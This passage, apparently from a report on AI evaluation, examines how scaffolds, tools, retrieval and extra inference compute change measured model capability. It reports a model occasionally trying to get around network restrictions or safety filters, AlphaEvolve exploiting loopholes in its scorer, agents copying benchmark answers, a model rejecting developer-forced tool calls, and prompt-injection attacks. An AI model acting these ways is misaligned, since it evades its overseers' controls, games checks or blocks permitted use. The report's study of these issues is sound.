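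In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the same conclusion from a larger set of tasks. They repaired an existing benchmark of long programming tasks and ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model for 2.7%. Both figures are small because most of the variance came from differences between tasks and between individual runs.

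However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in nearly every scaffold, which left little room for any scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with a minimal scaffold called Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of about 22 percentage points. Kimi K3 solved 41 with Pi and 45 with each of the other scaffolds.

### Cost, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Scaffolds often changed the resources an agent used more than its success rate. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, but its success rates were within two points of each other. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a similar finding from HarnessTax, a study that paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. By contrast, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which used seven scaffolds and three models, reports that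 both success and cost varied substantially.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work, usually with one general-purpose scaffold and one made for the particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard and found that, in the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this with about two years of falling prices, since the cost of a given level of performance has dropped roughly tenfold a year.

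They also estimated whether the scaffold or the model explained more of the differences between scores. They converted each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to a one-point gain near 0% or 100% than to one near 50%. They then predicted the log-odds from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about half of the variance. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

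This seems to contradict Dan and colleagues' finding that the model mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold, but the two analyses measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, so a scaffold that achieved the same accuracy for less money counted as better, whereas Dan and colleagues analysed success alone. The leaderboard also covers a much wider range of scaffolds than the three programming loops.

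Gundlach and colleagues reasonably call their analysis a first pass. The gains it reports depend on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted, meaning tuned to the benchmark in ways that would not help elsewhere. Most of them ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a scaffold was good or its test was easy. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the human researchers' guidance.

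A scaffold that uses less of the budget b per attempt can still raise what a system achieves, because the system can then make more attempts. This doesn't necessarily raise the best possible score.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and got an average score of 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 with OpenCode and 52.3 with Claude Code. The two commercial-grade scaffolds scored about nine points higher than the minimal mini-SWE-agent, but differed from each other by less than one point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern, with scores of 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8. A study that includes a poor or minimal scaffold will therefore report a larger effect than a study of only well-developed scaffolds, even if both test the same model.

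To find out where the nine points came from, Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Proper tools for reading and editing files raised the score by 4.6 points with Qwen and 3.5 with DeepSeek. Helper agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek. Helpers with general roles lowered the score. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, which is most of the gain from the commercial-grade scaffolds. A competent programmer could therefore probably reproduce most of the benefit.

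Compaction, which compresses the record of earlier work, lowered scores by 4.9 points with Qwen and 3.9 with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues suggest that it deleted requirements and details that the agent needed later. Compaction was also part of the set-up that brought GPT-6 Astra close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but there a few rules sum up most of what a player has learned, and a program of thousands of lines is harder to summarise. The benefit also depends on the size of the context window. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which better context management raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the window was small.

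Technical faults also account for some of the differences. The connection fault in Starace's study halved the apparent gap for Opus, and METR's scoring code marked down correct answers. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the test environments before two of their scaffolds would install. In 13 other runs, the grader crashed because an agent had rebuilt part of the software with the scaffold's copy of a program instead of the grader's. Faults like these are easy to mistake for a lack of capability, and a tester who tries only one scaffold may never notice them.

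#### Models trained with their own scaffold

A model may also do better in a scaffold that its developer used or had in mind during training. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights, and a model can learn these skills in a form specific to one scaffold. METR says that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to fit Claude, which no outside company could copy without access to the weights. They saw exceptionally good results from that pairing on one benchmark but say they can't determine the cause from their data.

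Devstral Small is a clearer case. Mistral AI developed it with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it solved 54 tasks in OpenHands, 44 in OpenCode and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. The two models without that connection did nearly as well in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands, or better. On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in Claude Code than in any other scaffold tested.

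Models do not always do better in their own developer's scaffold. On PolyWorkBench, GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, an independent scaffold, and only third best in OpenAI's own Codex. GLM-5.2, which has no connection with OpenAI, did best in Codex. METR found no advantage from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

When a model does depend on its developer's scaffold, an outside tester who uses a different one can badly underestimate it. On PolyWorkBench, Opus 4.8 came sixth of the eight models when run in Codex, behind the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B, but in Claude Code it came first of all the combinations of model and scaffold. As with the memory features on ARC-AGI-3, testing with what the developer provides largely avoids this error, but it can't show how the model would perform with a later scaffold that suits it better than anything its developer had.

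### Whether gains shrink as models improve

If stronger models needed scaffolds less, the gap between a model's test results and what it can do in later use would close as models improved. Some evidence from bug fixing suggests that stronger models do need scaffolds less. Hu and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks than mini-SWE-agent. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference was 5.5 points. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points.

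A scaffold's lead inevitably shrinks somewhat as scores approach 100%. A scaffold that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of success raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 95% only to about 98%. But OpenHands' lead also falls by more than half when measured in log-odds, from about 0.57 to 0.25, so the ceiling can't explain all of the shrinkage. The leaderboard has only two or three matched models for each scaffold, and its entries did not all come from one controlled experiment.

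Hu and colleagues' own runs are better controlled. They tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. One possible reason is that a weak model can't use a complicated scaffold and a strong one no longer needs it. Another is that developers have trained recent models heavily on bug fixing, which taught them what the scaffold used to supply.

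On more open-ended work, the stronger models gained more. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The result was similar on GitTaskBench's 54 tasks, in which the agent must work out how to use existing code. Both benchmarks require the agent to organise a long piece of work, and weaker models seem unable to benefit from the extra tools and steps.

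Starace found a similar split between easy and hard questions. After he removed the runs affected by the connection fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the easier questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The different tools in the ReAct runs affect all these figures, but they don't obviously explain why the gap shrinks on the easier questions and persists on the harder ones.

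Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show how easily such trends can mislead. They tested five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. If none of these models can use one of the scaffolds, scores with that scaffold stay near zero, and its gap from the best scaffold grows as the models improve. If two scaffolds reach the maximum score, the gap between them disappears. Adding a model from another family can make the gap peak at middle model sizes. Wang and Huang found all three patterns in their own data and concluded that the data could not settle the question.

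Their experiment does show how much a scaffold can help a very weak model. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every model size and led the weakest of the others by up to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smallest model, removing a single rule that stopped the agent from repeating the same call cut the score by 0.41 and left 8 of the 18 tasks with no output. A stronger model is less likely to need that rule. The nine-point gain on ProgramBench is a different kind of help, because it went to one of the strongest models in the comparison, on long tasks that the model was far from mastering. The definition of superintelligence covers many such tasks, so the shrinking gains on routine bug fixes are weak evidence that scaffolds will stop mattering near the threshold.

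## Tools, retrieval and code execution

A search engine can give a model facts that are missing from its training data, something that organising its work better can't do. How much a tool helps depends on what the task requires that the model's weights don't provide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that adding tools raised the model's score by half a percentage point on a test of research mathematics and by 53 points on a test of reading charts.

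### What happens in a tool call

Before the task starts, the scaffold places a description of each tool in the context, including its name, purpose and required inputs. Suppose the task requires the product of 48,271 and 90,613. The model writes a request that names the code interpreter and contains a one-line program, followed by a marker that the request is complete. The scaffold stops the model, checks the request, runs the program and adds the output, 4,373,980,123, to the context. It then runs the model again on the extended context.

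If the request contains a mistake, the error message comes back the same way and the model can try again. Every result uses part of the context window, and a few web pages can fill thousands of tokens. One remedy is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that makes several calls and returns only the parts the model needs.

The model normally decides whether to use a tool. Some developers' interfaces let a programmer force a tool call, but Claude Fable 5.2 rejects such requests, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

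The scaffold can retrieve documents before the model starts, as in the example of the date bug, or the model can search for them itself with a tool call. A model that runs its own searches can use a name it finds on one page as its next search query. It can also search its own past work. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex feature that keeps earlier context windows searchable, so the model can recover a test result missing from its notes.

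### Exact computation

When a model without tools multiplies two numbers, it generates the answer one token at a time, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A code interpreter gets the correct result every time. Running code helps most when a task requires long calculations or precise measurements.

Much of mathematics requires neither retrieval nor code execution. ArxivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of recent research papers, and each has a final answer that a program can check. Anthropic ran Opus 5 four times on each of 49 problems from June 2026. It scored 90.8% without tools (178 of 196 correct) and 91.3% with them (179 of 196). Opus 5 also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and human experts gave its proofs full marks.

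Chartography tests how well a model reads 100 specialised types of chart, such as contour maps and candlestick charts, and accepts any answer within a range that experts set for each chart. Opus 5 scored 29.6% when it could only look at the image and reason about it, and 83.0% when it also had a tool for cropping the image and a container, an isolated computing environment in which it could run code. With code, a model can enlarge part of a chart, find the position of a line in pixels and convert that position to a value on the axis instead of estimating it.

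Both runs used the maximum reasoning effort, so the model could already reason at length. Anthropic also found that, at lower effort settings, tools and reasoning together scored much higher than reasoning alone for the same or lower cost, which suggests that more inference compute was a poor substitute for the right tool.

The same tools helped much less on GDP.pdf, a test of whether a model can interpret long professional documents, such as dosage tables and contracts. Opus 5 met 83.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.5% with them. Even without tools, the model received the documents in its input, and it could evidently read most of what it needed directly.

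### Information newer or rarer than the training data

Opus 5's training data end in May 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 24 July. Without retrieval, the model has no information about the weeks in between, and the gap grows for as long as people use it.

Models are also unreliable at recalling rare facts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that also tracks invented answers, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

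Humanity's Last Exam provides the most paired scores. It has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, designed to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick search. For the runs with tools, Anthropic gave its models web search, a tool for opening web pages, programmatic tool calling and code execution.

| Model | Scores published | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
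|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | By October 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

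The September figures come from Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1, and the DeepSeek figures from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which cites DeepSeek's own results. OpenAI published only a with-tools score for GPT-6 Astra (57.2%), which isn't enough to tell how much the tools added.

Anthropic gave its models search and code execution together, so the gains don't measure retrieval alone. The gain for Opus 5 also changed by 1.4 points between July and September, which makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret. But DeepSeek's model gained far more than any of Anthropic's. It answered fewer questions correctly without tools, so it had more to gain from looking up the answers, although DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools the model had.

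In the September results, models that scored higher without tools gained less from using them, possibly because better models have already learned much of what a search would find. TecAdmin, using Anthropic's own figures, reports a score of 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2, so the smaller gains don't mean that scores with tools had reached a ceiling at 65%.

A simple search tool doesn't help much when the answer is hard to find. *BrowseComp* (Wei et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions whose answers are on the open web but take persistence to find. It reported that GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them from memory and 1.9% with browsing. In 2026, Opus 5 answered 90.8% with search and code execution. Opus 5 had more tools and a much larger budget than GPT-4o, but it was also much better at searching.

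### An outside check on the answer

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its original mistake. Checking the work with another program gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A test suite reports which tests fail, and a proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

BenchCAD shows how much this can matter. The model sees pictures of a machine part from several angles and has to write a program that generates the part in three dimensions. The score is

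overlap = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B),

where A is the model's shape and B is the correct one. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't overlap at all score 0. On 1,000 parts, Opus 5 averaged 0.366 without tools and 0.821 with a container and the cropping tool. With the tools, it could run its program, look at the resulting part, compare it with the pictures and correct the difference. Anthropic attributes the gain largely to this visual checking, though the container also let the model find ordinary programming errors before it submitted anything.

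Proof checkers can support much longer work. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced that the model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* explains that 1,000 agents converted an existing proof into a form that a computer can check, so the mathematical ideas came from people. A checker makes it practical to accept a huge body of text from many agents, because nobody has to take it on trust or read it all for errors. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

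### Acting on other systems

A model without tools can explain how to update a customer's record but can't update it, so tests of this kind of work give no meaningful score unless the model has tools. AutomationBench, for example, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications and checks what the applications contain at the end. A model that only wrote text would complete essentially no tasks, however well it understood them, because it would leave every record unchanged.

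With access to the applications, Opus 5 completed 26.0% of the tasks on the private test set. It had to find the right functions by searching, make dozens of interdependent calls, and follow the company's written policies. On OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard for up to 500 steps, it scored 70.6%.

These gains come from the access a tool gives the model, whereas the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from the knowledge it supplied. Access also lets the model's mistakes have effects outside the conversation. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, which a model limited to text could only have described.

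### AlphaEvolve: a model inside a search program

A checker that gives a score, instead of just a pass or a fail, can guide a search. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve on this principle, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program, the scorer, that measures how good any version is. The system then repeats four steps:

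1. It picks an earlier program from a database and places it in the model's context, along with other good programs and their scores.
2. The model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system runs the changed program and calculates its score.
4. It stores the result, so that the best programs can serve as starting points for later rounds.

The system searches for the program with the highest score. Two versions of Google's Gemini proposed changes to the programs, and the models' weights stayed the same throughout. Most proposals can be useless as long as the scorer identifies the few that help. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the current best one, since a weaker program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

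AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice. It did this by improving a program that searched for multiplication methods, and anyone can verify the result exactly by multiplying out the formulas. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

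All these results depended on the scorer. Without it, the model could still have proposed a useful change, but the system could not have picked it out from thousands of others or built on it. A version that kept returning to the original program instead of building on its best results did worse on the two problems the researchers used for the comparison. They name the need for an automatic scorer as the method's main limitation.

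A scorer can also reward the wrong thing. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The system sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of finding better mathematics, so the researchers had to write scorers without them. A specialist can usually spot and close such loopholes when the problem is mathematically precise, but this is much harder when the goal is vague.

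### The tools Astra wrote for itself

People wrote the scorers for AlphaEvolve and chose the tools for Chartography, but a model that can run code can also write its own tools. ARC Prize observed this when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the PRO-LONG scaffold, which gave the model a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

For each game, Astra wrote programs that read the board, modelled the rules, searched for solutions and planned moves. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a path through the maze, then one for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the board. Nobody had given Astra the rules, so it built this checker from its own observations.

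The code did work that would be slow and error-prone for the model to do in words. Once Astra had written a rule as a program, it could test a long sequence of moves without making any in the real game. This is especially useful in ARC-AGI-3, where extra moves lower the score.

ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It reports no PRO-LONG score for Astra, so we can't tell from this observation how much the code helped. The code can't have added much on these games, since Astra had already scored 99.9% without outside tools once it could keep its reasoning. More importantly, Astra produced suitable tools for unfamiliar games, which suggests that a list of the tools an agent has at the start of a task can understate what it will have by the end.

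### How much of the gain is in the weights

Although a search engine is separate from the model, the skill of using it is in the model's weights. Developers train models to recognise when they need a tool, write a suitable request, interpret the result and decide whether to continue. Davidson and colleagues defined tool use as "teaching an AI system to use new tools" and counted any fine-tuning this required as a one-time cost.

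For weights w, the gain from adding tools can be written

G(w) = C(w, s, t₁, b) − C(w, s, t₀, b),

where t₀ means no tools and t₁ means the full set. If the gain belonged entirely to the tools, it would be about the same for any model with similar abilities and enough room to improve. The BenchCAD results show otherwise:

| Model | Overlap without tools | Overlap with tools | G(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
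| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 | 0.244 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 0.455 |

Opus 5 was slightly behind Mythos 5 without tools, but far ahead when both had the same container and cropping tool. The difference in their gains must come from the models, most plausibly from how well each one inspects and corrects the parts it makes. A test without tools would have missed that ability. The amount of computation may explain some of the difference, since two models at their maximum effort don't necessarily use the same amount.

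BrowseComp provides similar evidence. Wei and colleagues found that browsing added only 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score, while Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to browse persistently, answered about half of the questions. Deep Research used a different and stronger model, so training in browsing doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, GPT-4o gained very little from access to the same web.

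Some capabilities therefore need both the tool and the model's weights, which is more accurate than saying that tools add capability to a model that had none. This makes a test without tools less reassuring, because the model may already have the training it needs when the test begins. Current models can also use tools they have never seen, given a description. In AutomationBench, the agent has to discover the functions it needs during the task. A tool released after the test may therefore work immediately with the old weights.

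Tests of a model miss only the gains from new tools that it can use without further training. If a new tool requires skills the model never learned, as browsing apparently did for GPT-4o, the model's developer will have to train it further, which produces a new model to test.

### Misleading results and missing checkers

Retrieved text enters the context whether or not it is true. A search can return an outdated page, a false claim that many sites have copied, or a correct statement about the wrong person. The model then has to judge the source with the same weights that lacked the information. A page can also contain instructions written to take control of the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic tests for this in coding, computer use and web browsing, and reports that Opus 5 resists it better than Opus 4.8.

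A tool also doesn't help if the model doesn't call it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A model that misjudges its knowledge this way may skip a search that would have corrected its answer.

Search can also make a model look better than it is. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam circulate online, so an agent may find an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic blocks known sources of the answers, has another model check the transcripts for copying, and marks copied answers as wrong. In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three cases of cheating that the earlier one had missed. The correction was tiny, but a developer that checked less carefully could overstate the gain from tools.

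For many kinds of work, no program can check whether the result is good. The Legal Agent Benchmark gives a model a set of case documents and asks for the kind of work a law firm partner would assign to a junior lawyer. In Anthropic's tests on 1,235 of these tasks, Opus 5 met an average of 93.7% of the experts' criteria but met every criterion in only 23.6% of the tasks. The model could read all the documents and run code, but it had nothing like a coding agent's failing tests to show which requirements it had missed.

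Another model can act as the judge when no exact checker exists, but its verdicts are much less stable than a proof checker's. On DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare finished reports. A search like AlphaEvolve's depends far more on its scorer, because it keeps whatever scores highest, including reports that merely appeal to the judge.

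## Extra computation at inference time

The same model, with the same tools, often does better when it can use more computation on a task. It can reason for longer, make many separate attempts, or write an answer and then check it for faults. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading models on computer-security tasks. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. How much of such a gain people can use depends on whether there is a way to identify the right answers, and each further gain usually takes several times as much computation as the one before.

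### Reasoning, repetition and search

One pass through a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and produces one token, so a model that answers a hard question immediately does very little computation before answering. If it first writes out intermediate steps, each extra token adds another pass, and the steps stay in the context for later passes to use.

Models reason at length much better after training for it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried to separate the effect of that training from the effect of length. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the late version of Sonnet 3.5 that he took to be its starting point. At equal length, Sonnet 3.7 scored 6 points higher on hard competition problems. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. The gains from training and length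 were 9 and 15 points on graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 points on a mock mathematics contest.

These figures come from a single pair of models. Two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had attributed about half of the improvement to each cause, using the same data. They noted that Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model even with its reasoning mode off, and Ord's method corrects for that. Ord says the training taught the model to use such long chains productively, so the 28 points required both the new weights and the extra tokens. If a tester limits a model like this to short chains, the ability is still in its weights, and a user can get it just by raising the limit.

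Repeated attempts work with any model, without special training, because random token sampling makes the answers vary between runs.

Search combines the two. The model writes an answer, criticises it, revises it and repeats the cycle, sometimes on several answers at once. Any model can follow these steps, but they help only if it is better at finding a mistake than at avoiding it. AlphaEvolve did not need to meet this condition because it used an automatic scorer.

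### Fifty attempts with a 5% chance

Suppose a model solves a given task with probability p in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of being right, the chance that all k = 50 independent attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 92%. Ninety attempts would raise it to 99%. But if p is 0.001, it takes more than 2,500 attempts to reach 92%, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will help.

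A benchmark score of 5% doesn't guarantee such a large gain, because it is an average over tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 50 attempts solve 92% of them. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, it still scores 5% with one attempt, but 50 attempts solve only about half the tasks.

Two papers from 2024 drew attention to this use of computation. Brown and colleagues found that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer rose predictably as the number of attempts grew over several orders of magnitude (as reported in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Snell and colleagues showed that using inference compute well, for example by generating several answers and selecting among them, can be more effective than enlarging the model (as summarised in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging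 for ARC-AGI-2*, Land, 2026).

The formula helps explain why the growth is often steady but slow. A task needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is about 30 attempts when p = 10%, 300 when p = 1%, and 3,000 when p = 0.1%. If a benchmark has similar numbers of tasks at each level, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved tasks, until the only tasks left are those the model has practically no chance of solving.

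### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if a right answer exists somewhere in the pile, but a user needs to know which one it is. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

q = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right (p = 0.05) and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05), the chance that an accepted answer is right is q = 0.05/0.0975, or about 51%. Fifty attempts produce on average 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts about 2.4 of the wrong ones. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the fifty answers is right, but only about a 51% chance that the user receives a right one. More attempts can't raise q, because q doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

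| Chance of success per attempt | Accepted answers that are right, if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | If it accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The bottom row is the least promising for solving very hard problems by brute force, because when right answers are rare, most of the answers accepted by a verifier that works well on easy tasks will be wrong. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no invalid proofs, so nearly all of pass@k is usable in formal mathematics. Test suites are less reliable. For example, a fix for the date bug that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass any test suite that doesn't include 1900 or 2100.

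Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect with short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each of several models, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than the share of tasks GPT-4o solved on its first attempt. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o with this verifier, however many programs they generated.

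More attempts can even make the outcome worse. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it worked and −c if it was faulty. If q is the probability that an accepted program works, accepting it is worthwhile only when q − c(1 − q) is above zero, so q must exceed c/(1 + c). When a faulty program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, q must be above 80%. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation.

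The study used models from 2024 or earlier and its tasks were short functions, so its numbers are weak evidence about current systems. But the limit applies to any verifier that accepts wrong answers. A better verifier raises the limit, as does a second check that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If each check independently accepted 5% of wrong answers, q in the example above would rise from 51% to 95%.

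### Majority voting

Without a verifier, the software can count the answers and return the most common one. This works when the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among 11 attempts raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 25%, and more attempts lower it further.

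When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. A 30% share is enough if the wrong answers are scattered, as arithmetic slips tend to be. But if a misconception also leads the model to the same wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost certainly pick that answer. The agreement also looks like evidence that the answer is correct, so the user may trust the error more than they would in a single response.

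Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Counting identical answers doesn't work for proofs or computer code, because two correct ones rarely have the same text. Stroebl and colleagues add that the gains from voting level off quickly. This happens because once one answer is clearly the most common, further attempts only confirm it.

### Twenty-nine candidates for one puzzle

Johan Land, an independent researcher, designed a system for puzzles in which the most common answer is often wrong. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has two guesses. Several rules may fit all the examples, so a solver can apply one of them correctly and still get the wrong answer.

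Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs receive the grids as text and others as slightly distorted pictures, and some write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then each read all the candidates' reasoning together and pick the two answers most likely to be correct, and the system combines their choices. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

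ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9% for Land's system on its semi-private puzzles in February 2026, the highest at the time. The same table lists GPT-5.2 at 52.9% on its highest reasoning setting and Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. The system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 but cost $38.99 per puzzle instead of $1.90. Failed calls to OpenAI's models probably raised the cost. On the public puzzles, where Land ran the system himself, it scored 76.1% and cost $19.69 per puzzle.

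Tools don't explain the gain, because the verified run didn't allow tool calls. Some candidates were programs that the system ran, but the model couldn't see the output and correct its code.

In the public results, most of the improvement over a single run probably came from having many varied attempts, and the judges added a little more. At least one candidate was right on 144 of the 167 test grids. Taking the two most common answers would have solved about 120, and the system with its judges solved 128. On one grid, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, and the judges picked out the only correct one. On another, the examples showed water flowing downwards and the test added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges rejected the few that had handled them correctly.

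Land, an outsider working alone, had a way to get 20 more points out of a new model within weeks of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Land submitted his system on the 15th of that month, having developed the method on earlier models. He expects the system's advantage to shrink as single models improve, and says that newer ones had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

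### A solver and a critic at the Mathematical Olympiad

Repeated attempts do little for a long proof in which every draft contains some error. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system that repairs the drafts. It used one model at a time, without web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a proof, following instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
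2. It reviews and improves its draft.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a grader and lists every error and gap in the argument.
4. It can then review the list and remove false complaints.
5. It corrects the proof and returns it to the grader.

The system accepts a proof only after it passes the grader five times. If serious errors persist, the system drops the proof and can start again from a new draft.

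The separate calls also get around a limit on reasoning length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft. Each later step was a new call, so the model could use up to 32,768 more.

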